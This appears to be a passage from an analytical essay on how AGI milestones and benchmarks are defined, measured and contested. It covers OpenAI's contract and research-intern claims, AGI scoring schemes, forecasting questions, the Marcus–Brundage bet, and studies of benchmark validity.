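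OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so this is an inference, but it is reasonable because the payments and the exclusive rights were the main things that had depended on the clause.

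| | Test for AGI | Who decides | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Nobody named | Little, without a way to count "most" |
| Agreement, 2019 | Almost the same words | OpenAI | Whether OpenAI had declared AGI |
| Agreement, 2023 (as reported) | Also able to earn about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI | Actual profits, but not the ability to earn them |
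| Agreement, October 2025 | No published criteria | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Whether the panel agreed |
| Agreement, April 2026 | None for the revenue payments | Nobody | The date and the cap |

Other industries have also had trouble with vague contract terms. Insurers sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster occurs. Reuters recounts that disputes over vague terms, including a five-year legal fight after a 2008 hurricane, pushed these contracts towards triggers such as the wind speed at a named place. Buyers of experimental drugs tie payments to whether the American regulator approves a treatment by a certain date.

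A precise trigger can miss the event it is meant to detect. A hurricane, for example, can flatten a town while the nearest wind gauge stays below the agreed speed. Insurers call this *basis risk* and accept some of it because they can add up the losses afterwards and see how far the trigger was off. OpenAI and Microsoft had no comparable way to check a trigger for AGI, and they eventually chose a calendar date.

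### The automated research intern

On 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced the expert panel, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, held a livestream about a more specific target. *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) quotes Altman's summary of the goal, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 that would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to run AI models. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal". *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) calls the system an "intern-level research assistant", and The Information paraphrases Pachocki as expecting AI that could do research at the level of an intern.

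These descriptions suggest a rough standard but don't provide a test, because they don't specify how long the tasks would be, how often the system would have to succeed or how much help it could have. The goal was a little more definite by March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days.

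On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The task length in OpenAI's definition stayed the same from March to September, so OpenAI did not invent that part for the announcement. It did replace "autonomous" with "under human direction" and add the restriction "well-defined". Both changes fit the usual meaning of an intern, who gets clear assignments and a supervisor. The definition also no longer mentions the GPUs, though Altman may have brought them up only to convey the scale of the project. The September wording looks more modest about independence than the March wording, but OpenAI had never set a threshold for success that it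 could lower. It had left so much open in 2025 that nobody can show it missed the goal either.

OpenAI also produced the evidence for success itself. An AI classifier sorted the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents by how long each would take a person, then judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI kept only the tasks with a clear outcome. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But in the last six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

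If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks, for example, and people intervened in more than half of those 60, the agents would have done fewer than 30 on their own. The interventions don't contradict the September definition, which allows human direction, and some may have been trivial. But these tasks take a person at most one working day, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. A system that does a few days' work probably needs even more help, and with enough help almost any system could meet the definition.

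Most of OpenAI's other figures measure how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices. Agents across the research organisation ran for 3.1 working days for every human working day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many researchers agents could replace. Eight hours spent by an agent on a failed idea add as much to the total as eight hours on a successful one. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these numbers might suggest. High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output.

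Better but less prominent evidence is that OpenAI's researchers were asking colleagues for technical help less often, and one team had stopped holding regular sessions for such questions. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that was handling these questions instead. Researchers had no obvious reason to reduce the number of requests, so the decline is harder to dismiss as the result of someone trying to hit a target. However, it concerns troubleshooting, which is a small part of an intern's research.

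Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That is true, although a company interested only in publicity would hardly have published the figure on interventions. A fairer test wouldn't be difficult to design. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI could give interns and its system the same assignments and the same amount of supervision, then have outside researchers judge the results without knowing whose they were.

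### Anthropic's index and the next target

Later in September 2026, Anthropic published its own index of how far it had automated its AI research and development. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

Unlike a milestone, a percentage doesn't require Anthropic to decide on a particular day that Claude has become a researcher, and it lets anyone compare one month with the next. Ratings that are always too high by about the same amount would still show a rise from almost nothing to a quarter. But models may overrate work that resembles their own, and outsiders can't easily check ratings of confidential projects.

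Shares can also mislead because they don't show whether AI has taken over people's work or added to it. If people at a company lead 74 projects and Claude starts leading 26 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for, Claude's share is 26 per cent. The share would be the same if Claude had taken over 26 of 100 existing projects. Neither the index nor OpenAI's milestone measures how much sooner the next model arrives, which is what most people want to know about automated AI research.

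OpenAI's next target is what Altman in 2025 called a "true automated AI researcher", due by March 2028. The September announcement describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The Decoder reports that he and Pachocki proposed to "define what that means" instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. It takes this to mean that they would define the automated researcher in 2028. If so, OpenAI could again fit the definition to what it has built. It still has time to publish a success rate, a limit on human help and the names of outside judges.

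The new goal is also changing how OpenAI talks about its purpose. TechRadar noticed that a statement of principles published under Altman's name in 2026 mentioned AGI only in passing. When OpenAI announced its research intern, it wrote at length about recursive self-improvement (RSI), and Willison remarked, "I think it's their new AGI". The new goal is different, but not clearly easier. A machine that could do all of OpenAI's research might be unable to work as a receptionist, but building it might also be a quicker route to a machine that could do both jobs.

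### Definitions by researchers

Researchers with less financial stake in the definition have also tried to make AGI measurable. METR traces definitions back to 1997 and lists OpenAI's alongside the scheme in a 2023 Google DeepMind paper. That paper, *Levels of AGI* by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, replaces the single threshold with five levels of performance and applies them separately to narrow and general systems.

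| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Like an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

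The two columns of examples prevent the mistake people made about chess, because Deep Blue can get a very high mark without being called general. To be given a level, a general system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what many people had meant by the term. They also wanted to judge systems by what they can do, whether or not anyone uses them, because otherwise a legal ban on machine doctors would count as evidence that machines can't practise medicine.

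Their scheme still needs a list of tasks, which they left to future work. They suggested a "living" benchmark that people could keep adding to. Without a shared list, two laboratories could agree on all five levels and still disagree about whether a system had reached the second.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues supplied a list in *A Definition of AGI*, released in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in mental tasks. To turn this into a score, they used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's results on different mental tests go together. The method works roughly like this:

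1. Divide mental ability into ten areas, such as mathematics and visual processing.
2. Give each area a maximum of 10 points, shared among narrower abilities within it.
3. Test the system on those abilities and add up the points. A well-educated adult's full range of abilities would be worth 100.

They scored GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was OpenAI's newest main model at the time:

| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
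|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The ten separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but neither model could form lasting memories from its experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They also describe how developers cover up such gaps, for example by giving a model a very long text to consult in place of a memory.

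The total depends on the decision to weight every area equally. If storing memories counted for 20 points and the other nine areas shared the remaining 80, GPT-5 would score about 51. A stricter evaluator might argue that general ability is only as good as its weakest part, and give it zero. The theory behind the areas doesn't determine how to weight them, because it describes how abilities vary among people. A person who is excellent at mathematics can also remember what happened yesterday, but GPT-5 showed that a machine can be excellent at mathematics without being able to do this.

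The definition is nevertheless much easier to argue about than OpenAI's. A critic can object to a particular weight or test and calculate what difference it makes. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest rephrasing questions to catch systems that were trained on the test. But unlike the charter's definition, theirs covers only mental abilities, so a machine could score 100 without being able to clean a hotel room. The score also does not directly measure profits. If OpenAI and Microsoft had used this definition, they could still have disagreed about whether a model had reached 100, but they would have known what the number meant.

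### Should AGI be the goal at all?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think better definitions won't solve the problem. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), they argue that the idea of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. One reason is what they call the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. For example, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract about AGI while one feared the other would declare it too soon.

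They describe several other traps. In a "goal lottery", a goal wins because of incentives, circumstances or luck instead of its merits. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a system's supposed generality to put off deciding what it is for and how to tell whether it works. They also think that talk of AGI worsens existing scientific problems, such as claims too vague to test. They argue that it makes political choices look like technical ones and excludes other disciplines and the people AI affects from decisions about AI's goals.

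Their remedy is to set many specific goals. A team building a tool for doctors, for instance, would have to say which decisions the tool should improve and for which patients. The team could then check whether the tool had improved them, and would have much less room to claim success by choosing a convenient meaning for "general".

The best reply draws on complaints McCarthy and Nilsson made in the 1990s. Specific goals can narrow a field until its members forget why they chose them, and a distant common aim gives people grounds to object when that happens. Without the aim of general intelligence, Deep Blue would have been a complete success, and nobody could have complained that it couldn't talk about chess. The aim may also lead researchers to methods that no specific goal would have favoured. OpenAI spent years training language models on all kinds of text, whereas a company that wanted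 only a translator could have concentrated on translation.

This is a good reason for researchers to keep an aim beyond their current target, but that aim doesn't have to be AGI. ARPA's hope of a machine that could take orders from a pilot was quite specific, and it was enough to show what Harpy lacked. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could easily accept such an aim. They would find it harder to explain where a very general method would come from if researchers had to justify every project by a particular use, although they want many approaches and could include the search for general methods among them.

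The idea of AGI can also serve as a check on narrow targets only if the people trying to meet those targets don't fully control what it means. A psychologist can look at GPT-5's ten scores and object that the model can't remember anything. Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft could object to a declaration of AGI only by arguing over the meaning of "most economically valuable work" with OpenAI, which had written the phrase and had the right to decide.

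## Do critics move the goalposts?

A company that writes its own definition of AGI can make it easier to declare success. AI researchers have long complained of the reverse, the AI effect, in which critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called this effect an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think*, because other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once researchers understand how a system works, people dismiss it as just computation.

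McCorduck's complaint is largely about the label "AI". A post office manager who calls an address reader a sorting machine rather than AI has expressed no opinion about intelligence. Brooks, by contrast, is complaining about people who think less of an ability once they know how a machine does it.

Some writers still accuse critics of moving the goalposts. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post from about 2025 on an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, describes people "clambering" to create tests that AI can't pass. The computer scientist Michael Kearns has suggested that people want to keep a special role for humans. That may be true of some critics, but their motive doesn't make their objections wrong. Learning how a machine does a task can also be a good reason to reconsider what the task requires.

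The evidence for the AI effect consists mostly of remarks like these, and public debate can seem to shift when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 100 people comment on AI. Before a contest, 40 of them think that winning it would show intelligence and 60 don't. The 40 have more reason to talk about the contest beforehand, and the 60 afterwards. Someone following the news would think opinion had turned against the test. A researcher would need to ask the same people before and after the contest to find out whether it had.

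### A test for the critics

When a machine passes a test and a critic is unmoved, people tend to call this moving the goalposts, whatever the critic's reason. At least three different things can be going on:

| What the critic does | Example | What the critic had said before |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the test because a machine passed it | Someone who called chess the height of thought now calls it arithmetic, and gives no other reason | Passing would show intelligence |
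| Drops the test because of how the machine passed it | Researchers trust a GLUE task less after HANS shows that models relied on repeated words | Passing would show understanding |
| Denies ever accepting the test | Hofstadter on the Winograd schemas | Passing might show only clever engineering |

Only the critic who drops a test simply because a machine passed it deserves the complaint. To find out whether a particular critic has done this, one can go through four steps:

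1. Find out what this critic, and not somebody else, said before the result about what passing would show.
2. If the critic had accepted the test, ask for a reason to drop it other than the fact that a machine passed. Other people should be able to check the reason, for instance by giving the machine slightly altered questions.
3. Ask whether the critic applied the same reason when machines were failing. Someone who quoted low scores as proof that machines can't think has no business calling the test meaningless once the scores rise.
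4. Ask what result would change the critic's mind next time, and write down the answer.

The date of a criticism matters because almost any test has flaws, and a motivated critic can find one after the result. Many critics said nothing beforehand, so nobody can fairly accuse them of changing their standard. But they get no credit for foresight, and their objections need separate evidence.

### Sceptics who can lose and sceptics who can't

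Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic about today's AI, has mostly kept his standard fixed. In essays from 2023 and 2024, he listed tasks that he thought a machine with general intelligence should manage, and at the end of 2024 he made a public bet on ten tasks drawn from them. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive, said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, and asked whether Astra could make progress on the same ten tasks.

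Marcus also accuses the other side of moving the goalposts. In February 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to a *Nature* essay that they read as claiming AGI had been achieved. They argue that the term originally meant flexible ability across many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and that recent writers have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work.

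This argument has some merit. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that when Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition, a test or a threshold. But the history is more complicated than Marcus and his co-authors suggest. Nilsson proposed measuring human-level AI by its ability to do paid jobs in 2005. Semafor reported in April 2026 that the physicist who invented the term AGI also thinks AGI has already arrived.

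François Chollet's standard did change. In 2019 he expected more of a program that could solve his ARC puzzles than he would credit to o3 in 2024. By the four steps above, the revision was mostly fair, because he had hedged his early claim and warned in advance about the mass-produced puzzles that ARC Prize later blamed for high scores. His case is weakest on the second step, because ARC Prize has not shown how much those puzzles raised scores.

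A standard can also stay fixed because no result could ever meet it. Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the thesis of their earlier book that AGI is mathematically impossible. Their argument relies on the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one case, followed for long enough, equals the average over many cases. They borrow a non-ergodic example, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. The average over all players therefore poorly predicts what will happen to any one of them.

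Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so no collection of past examples can represent what comes next. If so, good results in training and tests don't guarantee that a model will do well afterwards. This is a reasonable warning about benchmarks, but it doesn't show that a model can't keep doing well. People also learn from a limited past in a changing world, and they often manage.

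Their use of evidence falls short on the third step. They dismiss high benchmark scores as largely the product of contamination and faulty tests. Yet in October 2026 they cite the roughly 23 per cent that leading models scored on SWE-bench Pro at its release as a sign of how models do when they can't rely on training material. They admit that harder tasks explain some of the gap, but don't acknowledge that the best score had since passed 80 per cent.

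### Weakly general AI

Forecasters need to fix the goalposts in advance, since nobody can score a prediction about AGI without agreeing on what would count. The best-known attempt is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a question that opened on the site Metaculus on 18 January 2020. An early version with a bolder title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* (Metaculus), explains that AGI is hard to define precisely, so the author wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks. He thought this set a somewhat lower bar than another Metaculus question about matching people in an adversarial test.

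A single system has to meet four criteria that the author thought a typical college-educated person could easily meet. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, claimed that different models had already met three of them, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Criterion | Met, according to Mollick, by |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
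| Score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | None |

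The system must also be "unified", meaning that it should be able to, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report on its progress during the game. This rules out four specialised programs packaged together. Either a public demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers can settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts he chooses vote.

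Mollick's list is too generous. Even GPT-4 fell short of 90 per cent on WinoGrande, so it is hard to believe that the much weaker GPT-3 reached it, though the newest models probably do. The limit of ten SAT exams is a bigger problem, because developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. GPT-4's training data may well include more than ten exams, and outsiders can't check because developers rarely publish what the data contains.

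The Loebner criterion refers to a contest that no longer takes place. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 with the verdict "Ambiguous". A convincing result in some other Turing test would presumably count for the main question, but somebody would have to decide how similar that test must be to the Loebner contest.

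*Montezuma's Revenge* was a sensible choice in 2020. The player has to climb, jump over a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points, so a program that learns from its score has almost nothing to learn from at the start. Metaculus had already asked *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* in 2017, and the last estimate was June 2019. Learning systems built for Atari games did get good at it, but they needed far more than 100 hours of play. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* therefore judges that the main question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and that only this game keeps it open.

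### Why the forecast moved later

In early 2020 the median forecast for this question was 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It later fell to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. By August 2025 the median had risen to April 2027, and by July 2026 it had risen to August 2028, although AI systems had improved a great deal between those two forecasts.

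Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. In July 2025 Metaculus showed a one-in-four chance that the date would fall before 28 December 2025, an even chance that it would fall before 2 May 2027, and a three-in-four chance that it would fall before 9 May 2030. Suppose a forecaster held exactly those views, learned nothing new, and saw the end of December pass without a result:

| Period | Chance in July 2025 | Chance after 28 December 2025 |
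|---|---|---|
| Up to 28 December 2025 | 25% | 0% |
| Then up to 2 May 2027 | 25% | 33% |
| Then up to 9 May 2030 | 25% | 33% |
| Later | 25% | 33% |

The new median falls halfway through the third period's share. If that share is spread evenly over the period, the median is about November 2028, eighteen months later than before. By the same calculation, waiting until July 2026 would move the median to the middle of 2029. The actual median, August 2028, was earlier than that, so the later date doesn't show that forecasters thought progress had slowed. The calculation assumes that all forecasters withdraw their bets on dates that have passed, but some don't.

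The other reason is that the date depends on whichever criterion takes longest to meet. Better writing or programming can't bring it forward if only the game remains. A trader quoted in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against an early date for this reason, citing the game and the rule about a unified system. No large developer has an obvious reason to spend weeks on a video game from 1984, and there will be no result until someone tries.

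Metaculus also has a harder question about the first "general AI system", and the two medians have behaved quite differently:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Up to July 2026, forecasters moved their predicted date for the harder achievement earlier and their date for the easier one later. That makes sense if they were impressed by general progress but saw no one meeting the easier question's particular criteria. Time passing without success also delays the forecast less for the harder question, because forecasters had put little probability on those months. The two explanations are therefore difficult to separate.

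The users' votes are little help. In October 2025 the top factor was a Chinese war over Taiwan, followed by a joke about an AI at art school in Vienna. A serious suggestion about agents that could reliably carry out long chains of steps had one vote.

By late October 2026 the median for weakly general AI had moved earlier again, by almost a year. GPT-6 Astra may have contributed, since its best-known result in September was in unfamiliar games. Metaculus forecasters then gave a one-in-four chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. A past date is possible because the question resolves to the day on which someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges accept it only later. Some forecasters may think an existing model already qualifies, and others may not have updated their predictions.

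### Ten tasks and twenty thousand dollars

The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, relies on judges more than on benchmarks. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
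| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | With little or no human help, write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On the money alone, this is a good bet for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91 per cent (20,000/22,000). In practice the stakes are lower, because each has promised to donate his sum whatever the outcome and the winner only picks the charity. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per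 cent chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

They took some care over the harness problem. The successful AI can't be ten completely separate systems, but its users may spend roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work adapting it to a task. The judges may also count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it. A rule like that would improve the Metaculus question.

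In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten, but he is one of the two parties and no judge has ruled. His claim looks strongest for Nobel-calibre discoveries and weakest for some of the tasks for ordinary adults. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on nearly every level. That is at least relevant to learning a new video game, although commercial games are much richer than ARC-AGI-3's coloured grids.

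Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They did not say what fewer than eight would show, and it may be very little. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a machine that did all six would still need to do two of the hardest four for Brundage to win the bet. Almost no human could do that, and a machine could fail even if it were as versatile as any person alive. One of their readers pointed out at the time that the prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries went well beyond what he expected of AGI.

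### Freezing a mistake

Fixed criteria make it harder to explain away a wrong prediction. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* describes a bet offered by two people who expected slow progress. They would win only if at most one event on a short list happened by the start of 2026. The list included a score above 80 per cent on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional knowledge. By February 2025 traders gave the pair an 8 per cent chance of winning. Because the events were specific, the pair had little room to argue that the scores didn't count.

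The clearest example is Metaculus' question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), which concerned the first version of ARC. It resolved to 20 December 2024, the day of o3's result, about a year and a half before the median forecast. The question worked so well because it was only about a score, so disagreement over whether o3 was intelligent didn't affect how it resolved.

When a criterion stands for something larger, writing it down early also preserves any mistakes about what it measures. In January 2020, many people still considered the Winograd schemas a fair sign of common sense, though a system had nearly solved them two months earlier. The Metaculus question limits how much a model can practise on SAT exams but sets no such limit for *Montezuma's Revenge*. A language model was probably trained on walkthroughs that describe the game's rooms. If it explores all 24 within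 100 hours, it may meet the last criterion without the quick learning that the time limit was meant to test.

Fixed wording also leaves plenty to interpret. In a survey of AI researchers, one milestone was to outperform professional testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The full wording, given in AI Impacts' *Atari early* (2020), counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year. Checking that means judging what a laboratory could have done if it had tried. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* went through 32 milestones from such a survey and found it hard and subjective to say exactly which ones AI had reached. Even a forecaster judging her own prediction can have this trouble, as in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, where the writer decided she had been wrong to predict that AI wouldn't get a paper into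 a top mathematics journal that year, then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed.

Publicity makes tests more prone to Goodhart's law. *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event* discusses a plan for regular tests that would make AGI forecasts easier to resolve. One reader objected that people would push for higher scores on any well-known test and are good at raising them. The opposite seems to have happened with the Atari criterion, which developers have mostly ignored. But a company that wanted publicity could train a model on that one game and meet the question's literal definition of "weakly general AI" within a few months.

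Correcting a criterion isn't necessarily cheating. After Marcus and Brundage published their bet, the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task on proofs and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. The revised task covers only proofs that build on theorems already available in computer-checkable form, or that require a limited amount of reading beyond those theorems, and success means 20 out of 20 papers. The revision made the task easier, which favoured the optimist, and Marcus and Brundage published it as a note to the bet.

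Metaculus kept the tests in its question but changed what they were said to show. By March 2023, when Our World in Data (2023) reproduced the question, "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title had become "weakly general AI". This revision was also fair, because nobody had met the criteria and the new title improved on the claim that an Atari game and a maths exam could establish AGI. Changing the tests would be harder to justify now, because about 1,800 people have made forecasts on the existing wording. A separate, harder question avoids that problem but may not get much closer to the aim. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market with only seven traders, they put the chance at 76 per cent that the first system to satisfy the harder question would not be one the market's creator was comfortable calling AGI.

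## What studies of many benchmarks have found

The tests described so far are not a fair sample, because people write about a test mostly when something has gone wrong with it. Several groups have therefore examined dozens or hundreds of benchmarks at once. Others have rebuilt old tests with new questions, and their results reflect better on benchmarks than the individual cases do.

### The museum of everything

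The title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) comes from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a room of things that can tickle you. Its last door is marked "Everything Else" and leads outdoors.

Raji and colleagues argue that no finite benchmark can represent general ability, for much the same reason. Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and the language tests GLUE and SuperGLUE. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular earlier collections. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, called it an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", and others cited progress on it as progress towards general-purpose AI.

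Every test is finite, so that is a weak objection to a benchmark on its own. A driving examiner sees a candidate on a few streets and still learns something about how that person will drive elsewhere. Raji and colleagues make a stronger argument about how the tasks were chosen. They would expect the builders of a benchmark for general ability to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability, but they found that teams mostly used whatever material was easy to get. They also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that many researchers had pursued the best classifier of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

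They do not object to narrow benchmarks. They think the common task method worked for speech recognition because anyone could compare the test with the practical job. That comparison is not possible for "language understanding".

### How researchers built 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often benchmark builders take this kind of care. The study started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model narrowed them to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

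| What the articles did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". About 59 per cent of the benchmarks had either a disputed definition or none.

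The figure of 16 per cent matters most to readers of rankings. If one model scores 72 per cent on a test of 200 questions and another scores 69, each score has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The gap may be due to chance, and most of the articles gave readers no way to tell.

At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks used some questions because they were convenient, which can distort scores. For example, questions from a school mathematics contest that bans calculators contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on them and still fail with larger numbers.

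These percentages are based on what authors reported, so they may understate or overstate the benchmarks' quality. A benchmark without published evidence may still be good, and some of the evidence consisted only of authors suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers also had to use judgement. When two of them assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

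In *The Benchmark Trap*, a paper on power and injustice in AI evaluation, Branford and Kraft (2026) conclude from this review that the missing evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That goes too far, because a test can work even if its authors never showed that it does, and someone has to look at the scores to find out.

### Do the labels match the scores?

Psychologists have two standard checks for this. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same thing agree with each other. *Discriminant validity* means that they agree less well with tests of something else. For example, two kitchen scales should rank a set of parcels by weight in the same order, and a tape measure should match that order less closely.

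In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted both checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured: four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven aspects of safety, such as bias. They then compared the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The main results cover 48 benchmarks, because they excluded four on which the models were too close together and four with unreliable formatting.

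Capability benchmarks with the same label generally agreed with each other. But rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as well as they matched those on other reasoning benchmarks. Only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Many safety benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, even with tests that shared their label. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the safety tests are bad, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things.

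Benchmarks on which an AI judge grades written answers tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure. In one analysis, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than being meant to measure the same concept did.

The best example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a careless one. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on the other bias benchmarks. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a new model.

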